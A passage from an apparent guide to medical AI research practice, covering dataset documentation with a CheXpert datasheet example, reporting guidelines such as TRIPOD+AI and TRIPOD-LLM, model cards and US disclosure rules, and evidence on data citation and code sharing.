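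Curators who label data by computer can attach quality evidence to every file. *OpenBrain* (2026) releases computer-generated brain-region labels for 35,838 public MRI scans. Each scan has its own quality record, so users can drop doubtful cases or give them less weight, and the documentation can stay with a copied file. The team excluded scans with incomplete quality evidence and did not estimate missing ages or sexes. However, each record represents a scan rather than a person, so someone who took part in two of the 607 source studies could appear twice, perhaps once in the training data and once in the test data.

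Under item 1.3c, curators should report the proportion of missing values, the likely causes and any differences between groups. Patients who can't afford the journey to hospital, for example, may have fewer test results. If curators filled gaps with estimates, they should describe the method and release the original values too. It also helps to use separate codes for "not measured", "lost" and "not mentioned", which many datasets all leave blank.

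Alderman and colleagues want curators to lean towards disclosing a flaw when they are unsure whether it matters (item 1.3a). Some errors come from the measuring device (item 1.3d). For example, pulse oximeters, the clips that estimate blood oxygen through the skin, overestimate it in people with darker skin, so a "low oxygen" label based on their readings will probably miss more of those patients.

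Item 1.1c covers the dataset's purpose, funders, competing interests and uses to avoid. A specific restriction such as "Not for children" is more useful than a general warning because a reader can act on it. The datasheet's maintenance questions cover corrections, updates and old versions. Galanty, Luitse and colleagues (2024) warn in *Assessing the documentation of publicly available medical image and signal datasets* that undocumented changes between versions can lead to the same data appearing in both training and test sets.

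Few curators will be able to complete every item. Alderman and colleagues ask them to state and explain the gaps, ideally with a short reflection on each item instead of a yes-or-no answer.

### A worked example: the CheXpert datasheet

Garbin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, some of whom had helped build CheXpert, compiled their datasheet in 2021, two years after the dataset's release. They drew on the original paper, the website and the labelling program's public code. The most useful part of the datasheet is about the labels.

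For the training images, a program searched the impression section of each report for phrases that radiologists had listed. It then judged whether each mention affirmed a finding, denied it or left it in doubt. One affirmative mention makes the label positive. Without one, any doubtful mention makes it uncertain, and a finding with only denials gets a negative label. If the report did not mention the finding, the label is blank. For the 234 validation images, three radiologists looked at the X-rays themselves and the majority decided, with no uncertain or blank labels. The table gives the results for five of the 14 labels. (Atelectasis is a partial collapse of the lung.)

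| Finding | Training: positive | Training: uncertain | Training: negative | Training: blank | Validation: positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 38.6% | 5.2% | 15.8% | 40.4% | 28.6% |
| Atelectasis | 14.9% | 15.1% | 0.6% | 69.4% | 34.2% |
| Pneumonia | 2.7% | 8.4% | 1.3% | 87.6% | 3.4% |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | 4.8% | 5.6% | 9.7% | 79.9% | 46.6% |
| Fracture | 4.0% | 0.3% | 1.1% | 94.5% | 0.0% |

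Pneumonia is labelled uncertain about three times as often as it is labelled positive. Counting uncertain labels as positive gives a developer 24,809 pneumonia images, while discarding them leaves 6,039. Models trained on these two sets would have rather different targets, even if both papers called the target "pneumonia".

An enlarged cardiomediastinum is almost ten times as common in the validation set as in the training set. Differences between the patients may explain part of this, but more likely, radiologists often see a widened central chest and don't consider it worth mentioning in the impression. If so, treating a blank label as a negative would teach a model that many widened chests are normal.

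The validation set is also too small for some findings. It contains eight cases of pneumonia, so each missed case lowers the share of cases found by 12.5 percentage points. It contains no fractures, so nobody can use it to measure how well a model finds them. A larger test set had labels from five radiologists per image, but in 2021 Stanford was still keeping it private to score competition entries.

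According to the age table, only 769 of the 223,414 training images are of people aged 18 or under, and none are of children aged 2 to 12. Garbin and colleagues warn that models trained on CheXpert may do badly on children. They also warn that all the images come from one hospital and that about 15% of the patients account for half of the images. The dataset doesn't give the type of X-ray machine for individual images, so a user can't check whether a model has learned to recognise the machine.

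Other answers are weaker. Garbin and colleagues answer the question about missing information with "all instances are complete", although most labels are blank. They answer "No" to whether anyone could identify a patient, but the matching network described earlier has since paired CheXpert images of the same person very accurately. Their answer about errors describes how the team checked the labelling program against 1,000 reports but omits the scores, which are in the original paper. The dataset has no list of corrections, and the team had no plans to update it.

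CheXpert's training labels record what Stanford's radiologists chose to mention, which is not always what the X-ray shows. The dataset is still good for research on common findings in adults, such as effusion, if researchers explain how they treated uncertain labels and test their models on images from other hospitals. It is poorly suited to work on children, and its terms prohibit clinical use.

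### What users should do with the documentation

The 11 STANDING Together items for users list tasks that follow from such conclusions. Suppose a team plans to use CheXpert to train an X-ray tool for a general emergency department. Before testing, the team should list the groups that the tool might serve badly, with advice from clinicians and patients (item 2.2a). Children would be on that list. The team must then state that the training data contain almost no children (item 2.2b), and either find other data or limit the tool to adults.

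The team should report performance separately for each group it can test, with a margin of uncertainty (item 2.2d), and then look for poor performance in groups it had not thought of (item 2.2e). It should also compare the dataset's purpose with the tool's intended use (item 2.3b). Any weakness the team finds counts as a clinical risk, and it needs a plan to monitor and reduce that risk (item 2.4a). TRIPOD+AI, a guideline for papers on prediction models, covers what to report about the model itself.

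These tasks depend on what the dataset's curators provided. A team cannot report results by ethnicity if the dataset has no ethnicity field, but it should at least state that the field is missing.

### How complete the documentation is

Audits have found large gaps in dataset documentation, especially in how curators describe labels. Galanty and colleagues built a questionnaire of 45 items in 11 sections and applied it to public sets of MRI scans, eye photographs and heart recordings. They found weak documentation of missing values, labelling and sources of error. They also cite a check of competitions registered between 2021 and 2023 with MICCAI, a medical imaging conference. It found that 76% did not adequately report their labelling instructions, although the reporting rules explicitly required a link to them.

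In 2026, Muthu and Shalen scored four well-known imaging datasets on 22 points. BraTS, a set of brain tumour scans, scored highest at 39%, followed by the Medical Segmentation Decathlon at 30%, LIDC-IDRI at 27% and CheXpert at 20%. The datasets scored lowest, averaging 8%, on the provenance of labels, such as who made them, when and with what software.

These percentages probably make the datasets look worse than they are. Muthu and Shalen scored them against their own standard, which awards points for a special marker file and a particular image format. CheXpert got zero for both provenance and quality, even though its labelling program is public and its published documentation describes the radiologists' checks. The scoring rules allow half a point for information found only in a companion paper, so a more generous scorer could have given it some credit. A perfect score can also mean little,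 because the standard requires an identity for each labeller but accepts "LIDC-IDRI Radiologist Panel". Muthu and Shalen acknowledge this and say they aim to make poor datasets "*visibly* bad".

The newest audit tests whether developers can work with a dataset. *New Checklist Finds Public Imaging Datasets Often Unusable* (Yesil, 2026) describes the study, which was published in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*. A panel of 33 experts started with 16 draft items and settled on 14 for a checklist called TRAM-AI. Each item needed 75% agreement that it was both critical and feasible. The researchers then tried the checklist on ten public datasets. Compliance was 90% each for using a trusted repository, de-identification and linking images to patients, but only 30% for a standard file that assigns cases to training and test sets and 10% for an automatic check that the download is intact.

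"Unusable" seems too strong for these results. If a dataset links each image to a patient, users can make their own split by patient, although their results will then be harder to compare. Ten datasets are also too few to show how common the faults are. The study still usefully complements the others, because even a dataset with an excellent datasheet can have a corrupted archive.

Better documentation can show what a dataset lacks, but it would not supply the missing data. *Lack of children in public medical imaging data*, a systematic review, suggests that CheXpert's shortage of children is part of a wider pattern in public imaging data. A researcher who reads every datasheet may still find no suitable dataset.

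### Cost, privacy and the effect on users

Good documentation takes time, and the people who write it usually aren't the ones who benefit. Alderman and colleagues accept that small teams may struggle and want funders to pay for the work. Some of it is easy, since a short script can count patients by age and sex, and curators of a derived dataset can refer to the original documentation where it still applies. Working out who labelled what years later is much harder, so curators should record this from the start.

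If curators don't document a dataset, many more people have to work out the missing details themselves. By March 2021, CheXpert had been downloaded from 6,430 different email addresses. If each of those users had spent one hour working out what a blank label means, the total would have been more than three years of full-time work. Documentation may also help curators by making others aware of their data. According to *The Swiss Personalized Health Network Metadata Catalog*, researchers rarely reuse curated health datasets outside the group that made them, partly because others don't know that the data exist.

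Privacy is a more difficult objection, because the smallest groups are the easiest to identify and the most important to mention. The CheXpert datasheet has a row for three infants, all girls, which reveals little because the released files already list each patient's age and sex. In a rare-disease register from a small town, a similar row could point to one family. Alderman and colleagues recommend giving totals instead of individual details when those details could identify or endanger someone, such as a patient's sexual orientation in a country that punishes homosexuality. Very small totals can still be revealing, so curators could write "fewer than ten" or merge neighbouring groups, and explain that they did so. Leaving the group out would hide a shortage that users need to know about.

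There is little evidence that documentation changes what users do, and none of the audits above measured it. Galanty and colleagues list several benefits of datasheets, including better choice of data and easier detection of bias, but these are mainly reasonable expectations. The healthcare-cost algorithm gives some indirect support, because developers could correct it once researchers had shown what the label really measured. However, those researchers found the problem by studying the algorithm, not by reading a datasheet.

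Published papers also often leave out basic facts about their data. *Large Language Models for Mental Health Prediction* reviewed 201 papers and found that 122 did not give the number of people in their data. Most did give the number of documents, but a thousand posts could come from a thousand people or from ten. Only 43 reported any demographic details. The review's counts don't show how many authors ignored good documentation and how many never had any. To distinguish these causes, researchers could give two groups the same dataset and task, give only one group the datasheet, and count how many people in each group notice that the validation set has no fractures.

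## Stating a model's assumptions and limitations

A dataset's documentation describes the patients whose records a model is trained on. The model's developers must also state what the model is for, what exactly it predicts and when, how they tested it, and where they have not tested it. Readers need these facts to judge whether a good result would hold for their own patients. Authors usually put them in a paper or a model card, and a limitation statement should then explain which conclusions the facts rule out.

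### Choosing a reporting guideline

TRIPOD+AI is the main guideline for models that estimate a patient's risk. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) replaces the 2015 TRIPOD checklist, which dealt mainly with traditional regression. The guideline covers diagnostic models, which estimate whether a patient has a disease now, and prognostic models, which estimate whether something will happen later. It has 27 main items, divided into 52 subitems. In the second round of the Delphi survey on the draft, 179 of the 200 participants came from Europe or North America and one came from Africa, so the list mostly reflects what researchers in richer countries consider essential.

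Two newer guidelines cover generative models. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) extends TRIPOD+AI to systems that write text. *The Minimum Information about CLinical Artificial Intelligence Checklist for Generative Modeling Research* (Miao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposes MI-CLAIM-GEN, which also applies to models that generate or interpret images.

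| Study | Guideline |
|---|---|
| Builds or tests a model that estimates risk, by any method | TRIPOD+AI |
| The same, with an analysis of differences between hospitals | TRIPOD+AI and TRIPOD-Cluster |
| Measures how accurately an AI test diagnoses a disease | STARD-AI |
| Applies AI to medical images | CLAIM |
| Builds, prompts or tests a language model | TRIPOD-LLM |
| Uses another kind of generative model | MI-CLAIM-GEN |
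| Tries a tool in live care or in a clinical trial | DECIDE-AI or CONSORT-AI |

These categories overlap. A model that estimates the probability of pneumonia from a chest X-ray fits TRIPOD+AI and CLAIM, and perhaps STARD-AI. A sensible approach is to follow the guideline that matches the paper's main claim, unless the journal requires another, and borrow items from the others where they fill a gap. Some studies have to borrow. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* notes that neither TRIPOD-LLM nor MI-CLAIM-GEN was made for randomised trials, although they contain most of the details that such trials fail to report.

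A team could report every item on the TRIPOD+AI checklist and still have tested its model on the wrong patients. Collins and colleagues state that TRIPOD+AI is not a tool for appraising a study's quality, and they refer readers to PROBAST+AI for judging the risk of bias.

### What to disclose under TRIPOD+AI

Suppose a team has built a model that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays of adults in an emergency department. Under item 3b, the team states the target patients, the model's purpose, its place in the care pathway and its intended users. Writing only "detects pneumonia" is not enough, because a tool that advises a doctor at the bedside needs to meet a different standard from one that reorders a radiologist's queue.

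The team then describes where the data came from and its dates, the type and number of hospitals, and the rules for including patients (items 5a to 6b). It does this separately for the data used to build the model and the data used to test it, and lists any differences between the two (item 16).

The team needs to define the outcome precisely, including how and when it was assessed, and state the time horizon, which is how far ahead the model predicts (item 8a). "Pneumonia" could mean a phrase in a radiologist's report, a positive laboratory test or a prescription for antibiotics, and a model could predict one of these well and another badly. The team also needs to state when it measured each predictor, or piece of information the model uses (item 9b).

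Items 11 and 27a both cover missing data. Item 11 concerns the study itself. For example, if the team excluded everyone without a blood test, the results apply only to patients whose doctors had ordered one. Item 27a concerns later use of the model and is easier to overlook. A hospital needs to know what to do when an image is blurred or a value is missing, because the model may still produce a high-confidence prediction.

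Authors should also explain how they divided the data (item 12a), how they chose any cut-off between a positive and a negative result (item 15), and how well the model performed, with confidence intervals and results for key subgroups (item 23a). A good overall figure can hide poor performance in a subgroup. For example, a model might detect 270 of the 300 patients with pneumonia in the test data (90%), but only 42 of the 60 aged 75 or over (70%), compared with 228 of the 240 younger patients (95%).

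Calling a model "validated" leaves out most of its assumptions and limitations. Collins and colleagues write that "there is no such thing as a validated prediction model", and prefer the word "evaluation". A team can show that a model worked on certain patients in a certain period, and readers have to decide how similar their own patients are to those patients.

Item 26 covers limitations and their effects on bias, uncertainty and how far the results generalise. A statement that the sample was small meets only half of the item, because it leaves out those effects. The separate 13-item checklist for abstracts has no item on limitations, which seems a mistake because many people read only the abstract.

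### A hidden assumption in kidney-disease research

The time of prediction is easy to leave out, and it can determine whether a model is useful. Suleiman, Garba and colleagues (2026), in *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, reviewed 169 studies that applied AI to chronic kidney disease. They counted a study as predicting the future only if it had an identifiable starting point, used information available by then, and predicted a later kidney outcome over a meaningful period. Of the 169 studies, 46 qualified, 122 detected disease that patients already had, and one was unclear.

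All 70 studies based on public benchmark datasets detected current disease rather than predicting future disease. Sixty of them used the same table of 400 cases or a direct copy of it.

Detecting current disease is a legitimate aim, and "prediction" in TRIPOD+AI covers diagnosis too. But many readers would assume that a model that "predicts" kidney disease can be used to warn people before they have it. Doctors diagnose the disease mainly from creatinine, a waste product in the blood, and from protein in the urine. Many models that detect current disease use such measurements as inputs, taken at about the same time as the diagnosis. Several studies reported accuracy at or close to 100%, but with such inputs, a near-perfect score may show little more than that the model has learned the definition of the disease.

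Forecasting a disease is harder than detecting it once blood tests are abnormal. One model that forecasts worsening kidney disease scored 0.93 on internal data and 0.85 on outside data, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. A clinic that compared only headline scores would pick the higher-scoring benchmark model, which raises the alarm only when the blood tests are already abnormal.

A paper would prevent the misunderstanding by stating, "The blood tests and the diagnosis date from about the same time. We did not test whether the model can identify people who will develop kidney disease later." Authors who followed items 8a and 9b would have to write something like this.

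Suleiman and colleagues searched only one database, Scopus, for their review. They also found no clearly identifiable independent test data in 136 of the studies. That seems too many, since machine-learning researchers routinely hold some data back for testing, so their coding was probably strict. The result for the benchmarks is more solid, because nobody can forecast a later illness from a table that records each patient once.

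### Turning a test result into a limitation statement

Another assumption concerns prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease. Suppose the pneumonia model flags 90% of patients who have pneumonia (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of those who don't (its specificity). The table compares 1,000 patients in an emergency department, where 30% have pneumonia, with 1,000 in a screening clinic, where 1% do.

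| | Emergency department | Screening clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with pneumonia | 300 | 10 |
| Correctly flagged | 270 | 9 |
| Patients without pneumonia | 700 | 990 |
| Wrongly flagged | 70 | 99 |
| Total flagged | 340 | 108 |
| Share of positive results that are right | 79% | 8% |

The model is the same in both places. In the clinic, though, there are so many healthy people that even a 10% error rate among them produces far more false alarms than there are cases to find. The general formula for the share of positive results that are right, known as the positive predictive value, is:

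(sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

With these figures, half of the positive results are correct when 10% of patients are ill. Specificity would have to rise to about 99% for the screening clinic to get close to half.

A paper on this model could easily end with a boilerplate limitation statement:

> This study has several limitations. Further validation is needed before clinical use.

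A useful one might read:

> We tested the model on 1,000 adults at one emergency department, 30% of whom had pneumonia. Sensitivity was 90% (95% confidence interval 86–93%) and specificity was 90% (88–92%), so 79% of positive results were correct. At the same sensitivity and specificity, only about 8% of positive results would be correct in a clinic where 1% of patients have pneumonia. We have not tested the model in such a clinic, on children, or on images from portable machines. The model detected only 42 of 60 cases in patients aged 75 or over, so a negative result should not rule out pneumonia in this group.

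The second version is longer, but a doctor at a screening clinic could read it and decide not to use the model. The 8% is a calculation rather than a measurement. Patients at a screening clinic may have milder pneumonia that is harder to see, which would reduce sensitivity and put the true figure below 8%. The authors can't know the exact number, but a rough estimate is enough for a warning.

Readers need a tool's intended use stated next to its error rates, because a low share of correct alarms does not always rule the tool out. In the Greater Manchester silent trial described earlier, the system flagged about 96% of known lung cancers and 22% of ordinary X-rays. If 1% of ordinary patients have a detectable cancer, as the researchers assumed, roughly 4% of flags are correct. That may be acceptable when a flag only moves an X-ray up the queue, but it would not be if every flag led to a biopsy.

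### Language models and model cards

TRIPOD-LLM has 19 main items and 50 subitems, some of which apply only to certain study designs or tasks. Many follow TRIPOD+AI, and the additions deal with ways a language model can change or behave unpredictably. Authors report the model's name, version and last training date (item 6a), the prompts and settings (item 6c), and the dates of the oldest and newest text in the data (item 5c). If they tested a model that only its owner can inspect, they also give the date they ran it (item 7c), because the owner may have changed it since. Item 19d covers the intended input, the user and the degree of human oversight.

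The checklist's detailed items on intended use, 3b and 19d, apply only to studies that evaluate a language model. A team that trains a new medical model has to state its task and healthcare context (items 1 and 3a), but not who should use it or how closely a person should oversee it. The checklist also has no separate item on results by patient subgroup, only a general one on fairness. Authors would do well to also follow items 3b and 23a from TRIPOD+AI.

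MI-CLAIM-GEN is stronger on how researchers select patients and test data. Miao and colleagues reject phrases like "patients diagnosed with diabetes were included" and want the exact diagnostic codes, or the search terms if researchers picked patients from written notes. They also want authors to describe how de-identification, such as shifting dates or hiding ages, might affect the results. Results by subgroup are "strongly encouraged".

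The most distinctive requirement is that anyone who tests a generative model on public data should list possible memorisation as a limitation. Developers train these models on almost every public dataset, so a model may already have seen the test questions and answers. Researchers can check whether the model can reproduce large parts of the dataset, but even if it can't, it may have memorised some of the data. The practical drawback is that this limitation applies to the datasets that other teams can use to repeat the work.

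Model cards give similar information to people who want to use a model rather than read a study about it. Google's *MedGemma 1 model card* describes a family of open models, first released in 2025, that developers can adapt for medical text and images. The table compares this card with the two TRIPOD checklists.

| Information | TRIPOD+AI items | TRIPOD-LLM items | MedGemma card |
|---|---|---|---|
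| Intended use | 3b | 1 and 3a in outline; 3b and 19d, evaluations only | A starting point for developers; not for directly informing care |
| Patients | 5a–6b, 20b | 5a, 5b, 16b | Names the datasets, with few patient details |
| Outcome | 8a–8c | 7c, 7d | Names the benchmarks and scores |
| Time of prediction | 8a, 9b | Only follow-up time, in 16a | Nothing |
| Missing or poor inputs | 11, 27a | 5e, 19e | Nothing |
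| Test design | 12a, 16 | 5a, 7e, 16d | Lists public and internal test sets |
| Subgroup results | 23a | Only fairness in general, in 19a | None |
| Untested settings | 26, 27c | 19b, 19g | Several images at once; longer conversations |

The most useful limitations in the MedGemma model card are the specific ones. Google had not evaluated the model on tasks involving several images, so developers know that comparing today's X-ray with last month's is untested. The card also warns about memorisation and recommends testing on data that is not public. It records a bug that slightly degraded performance on images until July 2025.

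The performance tables in MedGemma's model card need more explanation. The smaller model scored 88.9 out of 100 on common findings in MIMIC-CXR, which was part of its training data, and 48.1 on CheXpert, which is not on the card's list of training sets. Differences in the labels may explain some of this gap, since radiologists had checked the MIMIC test labels, but the card does not discuss the gap. On a set of African medical questions, one large version scored 84 and another 72. The test had 25 questions, so the difference is three answers. Confidence intervals would have shown how imprecise these scores are.

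### How often authors comply

The best recent evidence on reporting comes from radiology. Suh, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, checked 246 papers from late 2022 to the end of 2024 against key elements of TRIPOD-LLM and a similar checklist. Every paper named its language model, but few gave enough detail for anyone to repeat the test:

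| Detail | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Exact model version | 27.6% |
| Date the researchers used the model | 35.8% |
| Full prompts | 41.1% |
| Number of times they asked each question | 22.8% |

Reporting did not improve after TRIPOD-LLM appeared online in July 2024, and the share of papers with full prompts fell from 52% to 30%. The study is weak evidence about the guideline's effect, because the later group covers only about five months and many of its authors had probably finished their work before they could have read the guideline. It is still good evidence that reporting was poor.

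Smaller reviews had similar findings. *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* reviewed eight chatbot studies and found that none published its full prompts and only one cited TRIPOD-LLM. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* applied the checklist to 23 studies and found that most explained their background and aims well, but often omitted details of the data and prompts and seldom shared code.

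There is less direct evidence on TRIPOD+AI. The kidney-disease review gives indirect evidence, because Suleiman and colleagues used PROBAST+AI to judge the same kinds of detail. They found that 168 of the 169 studies reported predictors too poorly for them to judge the risk of bias from the predictors. Only 12 studies checked calibration, which means checking, for example, whether about 20% of the patients given a 20% risk turn out to have the outcome.

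Older evidence suggests that publishing a guideline is not enough. In *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues (2020) reviewed 66 models from the first months of the pandemic. Most of the reports described neither the study population nor the intended use, although the original TRIPOD checklist had been available for five years. The emergency excuses some haste, but the model developers could have written a sentence on intended use in a few minutes.

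### The US rule on predictive tools

US rules have required some software makers to disclose this kind of information. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of HHS, certifies electronic health-record software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals rely on it to take part in certain Medicare programmes. According to MLO's *HHS finalizes rule to advance health IT interoperability and algorithm transparency*, more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified software.

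ONC (2024) revised the certification criterion for decision support in a rule known as HTI-1. From January 2025, developers had to give users 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supplied, such as an alert for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these covered who built and funded the tool, its intended use and patients, known risks and limits, training data, validation, performance, and plans for maintenance and monitoring. Research papers on models don't usually include such plans. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) says the duty applied to tools supplied as part of certified software, so it presumably did not cover a model that a hospital had built or downloaded itself.

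In December 2025, ONC proposed a new rule, HTI-5, that would drop these requirements, which it calls "model card" requirements. The final rule, issued in October 2026, removes 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, rather than the 34 ONC first proposed to remove. But it still eliminates the model card requirements, as Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*.

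The source attributes still formally apply in early December 2026, but the requirement will soon end. GAO's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* gives the rule's effective date as December 28, 2026, with a few provisions taking effect on January 1, 2027. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* listed the decision-support change as taking effect with the rule. After that, a hospital that wants the information will have to ask for it, ideally before signing a purchase contract. Developers have already compiled it for their existing tools, so they would have little excuse for refusing.

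### Whether readers act on limitations

ONC justified the removal partly by citing a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. The challenge is fair, but ONC raised it less than a year after the requirement took effect, which left little time to gather evidence of utility. There seems to be no good direct evidence on whether clinicians make different decisions after reading a list of limitations.

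Some limitation statements seem written mainly to protect their authors. "Further validation is needed" applies to any model and lets authors say afterwards that they gave a warning. Parts of the MedGemma card are similar. Google writes that all outputs require independent verification, which is true but doesn't help developers identify the outputs most likely to be wrong. The card's sample code tells the model that it is an expert radiologist and asks it to describe an X-ray. Whatever limitations the card lists, a developer who copies that code will within minutes have something that looks like a diagnostic tool.

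The case for limitation statements is stronger for specialist readers. Wynants and colleagues advised against using any of the 66 covid-19 models in practice, partly because the reports were vague. Suleiman and colleagues could separate forecasting from detection only where papers gave enough information about timing. Reviewers like these, and hospital staff who choose software, have the time and training to use such details, and their decisions can affect many patients. Writing the statement may also help a model's developers. A team that has to list when it measured each predictor might notice that one of them is a test doctors order only after making the diagnosis.

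Stating specific limitations probably helps the people who select and review models, while boilerplate mostly protects authors. A simple test for boilerplate is whether the sentence could appear unchanged in a paper about a different model. Even a good statement may never reach the doctor who sees the model's output, so developers should build the most serious limits into the software where they can. For example, if nobody has tested a model on children, the software can check the patient's age and withhold the result if the patient is a child.

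## Citing data and releasing code and checkpoints

A limitation statement helps readers judge a result. To check it, they also need to know exactly which data the researchers used and have access to the code and sometimes the trained model. The main obstacle to citing data and sharing code is the effort involved. Releasing a model trained on patient records is a harder decision, because the checkpoint may contain traces of those records and nobody can recall it once other people have copies.

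### What to cite

Owners of medical datasets often want several citations. *Dr.Aid* (2021), which describes software for tracking data-use rules, lists three for MIMIC-III, an older release of the intensive-care records. Authors should cite the paper that describes the dataset, the dataset with its DOI (an identifier that still works if the web address changes), and the paper about PhysioNet. The first citation points readers to an account of how the team collected the data, the second identifies the files, and the third credits the repository.

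Released models can come with similar requests. *Medical AI Research Foundations* (Azizi, Freyberg and colleagues, 2023) is a set of Google's image models on PhysioNet. Users should cite the release with its version number and DOI, the original research paper, the PhysioNet paper and any parent projects. BIMCV requires anyone who publicly describes a model built with PadChest to cite the PadChest article and not to imply that BIMCV endorses their work.

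If one organisation supplied the data and another distributes it, authors should name both. Harvard distributes ReXGradient, for example, but the X-rays came from Gradient Health, so a reader who wants to know why some patients are missing may have to ask Gradient Health.

Version numbers matter because dataset owners add patients, fix errors and change labels. *Physical restraint use in a United States intensive care unit* has a good data statement, which names MIMIC-IV version 3.1 and links to the code for extracting the patients, processing the data and running the statistics. The study covers 2008 to 2022, so a team that repeated it on a version whose data end earlier would find fewer patients and might blame the code.

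According to *Leveraging MIMIC Datasets for Better Digital Health* (2025), researchers who try to repeat published tests of models that predict death often report sample sizes that differ from the originals by 25% or more. Researchers usually write their own database queries for each project, which probably explains more of the difference than changes between dataset versions do. But if a paper gives neither the version nor the query, nobody can tell which caused the difference.

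A derived dataset has its own version number and DOI, so anyone who combines MIMIC-CXR images with MIMIC-CXR-JPG labels should cite the version and DOI of each.

### The duty to share code

Clause 9 of PhysioNet's *Credentialed Health Data Use Agreement 1.5.0* requires anyone who openly shares results to put the code used to produce them in a repository that other researchers can access. Johnson and colleagues summarise this as a duty to release code with any publication that uses the data.

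The clause's wording seems to go further, because a preprint or a public blog post also disseminates results, though an internal company report does not. Offering code "on request" would not satisfy the clause, since the code has to be in a repository. The clause makes no exception for companies or for teams that hope to sell their software. However, it doesn't set a deadline, require that the code works, or cover checkpoints.

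BIMCV's rule for PadChest covers more but is weaker. Under clause 2, a publicly referenced model is "suggested to be shared including the code and model weights", so a team that keeps both private does not break the agreement.

Releasing code carelessly can break PhysioNet's separate ban on sharing data. *OpenSAFELY*, which describes a platform for analysing health records, warns that research results can end up in scripts or their comments. Notebooks are a particular risk because they save code with its last output, which may include rows of patient records. Authors should clear those outputs before uploading. They should also check the repository's history, because a file deleted from the current version usually remains in older ones.

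### What a usable release contains

Researchers can make a study repeatable without publishing restricted data. *M4Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that derive clinical variables from hospital records, for example, releases its evaluation code, task descriptions, instructions for rebuilding the databases, and a record of each run. It leaves out the MIMIC-IV and eICU records, the databases made from them, the reference answers, and any row-level output. Someone with PhysioNet access can rebuild the missing parts.

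The table lists what a release for a typical prediction model should contain.

| Part | What to include | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cohort selection | The database query, with the number of patients left after each step | Another team studies different patients |
| Preprocessing | Code for units, missing values, image sizes and label rules | The same patients produce different inputs |
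| Data split | A script that recreates the split by patient, with expected counts | One patient's images end up in both training and test data |
| Training settings | Learning rate, length of training, random seeds, and the rule for choosing the final checkpoint | Retraining produces a noticeably different model |
| Evaluation | The script behind each reported number, including cut-offs | Nobody can tell whether a gap comes from the model or the scoring |
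| Software | The exact version of every package, and the hardware | The code fails or gives different results |
| Instructions | How to get the data, which script to run first, and what output to expect | Users have to guess |
| Licence | A standard open-source licence | Others have no clear permission to reuse the code |

Researchers can easily underestimate how much detail a cohort description needs. If a paper describes its cohort as "adults who spent at least 24 hours in intensive care," readers may not know whether all three stays count for a patient who had three. The query used to select the cohort shows which stays were included. For common tasks, researchers can start from the MIMIC Code Repository, a shared collection of scripts for extracting and preparing the data.

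A random seed alone may not reproduce a split, because another version of the software can produce a different list of patients from the same seed. Comparing patient counts with the expected counts catches some of these errors. A checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents, is better because it changes if even one patient in the list is different.

It also helps to include a few invented patient records in the right format, so that anyone can confirm that the code runs before spending weeks applying for the real data.

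### How often researchers share working code

Older figures for code release are very low. *The Role of Publicly Available Data in MICCAI Papers* (2019) covered 500 papers from the MICCAI imaging conference between 2014 and 2018, of which 36 (7.2%) released code. *OpenSAFELY* cites a meta-analysis that put the share below 0.5% for medicine and the health sciences as a whole.

The best recent evidence comes from Sounack, Giancotti and colleagues (2026), in *Code Sharing In Prediction Model Research*. They collected papers that cited TRIPOD or TRIPOD+AI by August 2025 and kept the 3,967 that built, updated or tested a prediction model and were available through an open archive. They then used a language model, GPT-5.2, to search these papers for code. When checked against 500 papers that two researchers had labelled by hand, it found the right repository links 92.3% of the time.

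Only 482 papers (12.2%) shared code. The rate was 15.8% for papers from 2025. Code sharing is probably less common in the field as a whole, because authors who cite a reporting guideline are likely to be more careful than average. The count includes 102 papers whose code the team could not inspect because it was in an appendix or on an unsupported website.

Sounack and colleagues then had GPT-5.2 examine the 380 repositories they could download:

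| Feature | Share of repositories |
|---|---|
| README file (basic instructions) | 80.5% |
| README that explains the purpose and expected output | 52.1% |
| List of required software | 37.6% |
| Software versions | 21.6% |
| Data or sample data | 37.1% |
| Licence | 35.3% |
| Hardware requirements | 8.4% |
| Automated tests | 3.9% |

About 82 repositories listed software versions, equivalent to 2% of all the papers in the review. Sounack and colleagues did not run the code, so these 82 may not work either. They cite an earlier study that tried to run notebooks from biomedical papers and found that only 5.3% ran from start to finish.

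Firm rules seem to increase sharing. *PLOS Computational Biology* made code sharing mandatory for papers submitted after March 30, 2021. According to *Advancing code sharing in the computational biology community*, 61% of the journal's papers shared code in 2020, compared with 87% of those submitted under the new policy. The rate had already been rising, so the policy may not account for the whole increase. The journal's authors are also computational biologists, who are more used to sharing code than most doctors.

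TRIPOD+AI encourages code sharing in item 18f, while the original TRIPOD checklist has no such item. Among papers from 2025, 29.7% of those citing TRIPOD+AI shared code, compared with 11.8% of those citing TRIPOD. This is weaker evidence than the journal's figures, because authors who choose the AI guideline probably already write more software. Sounack and colleagues also found that journals with more code sharing did not necessarily have better repositories. They are developing an extension, TRIPOD-Code, that will cover what a repository should contain.

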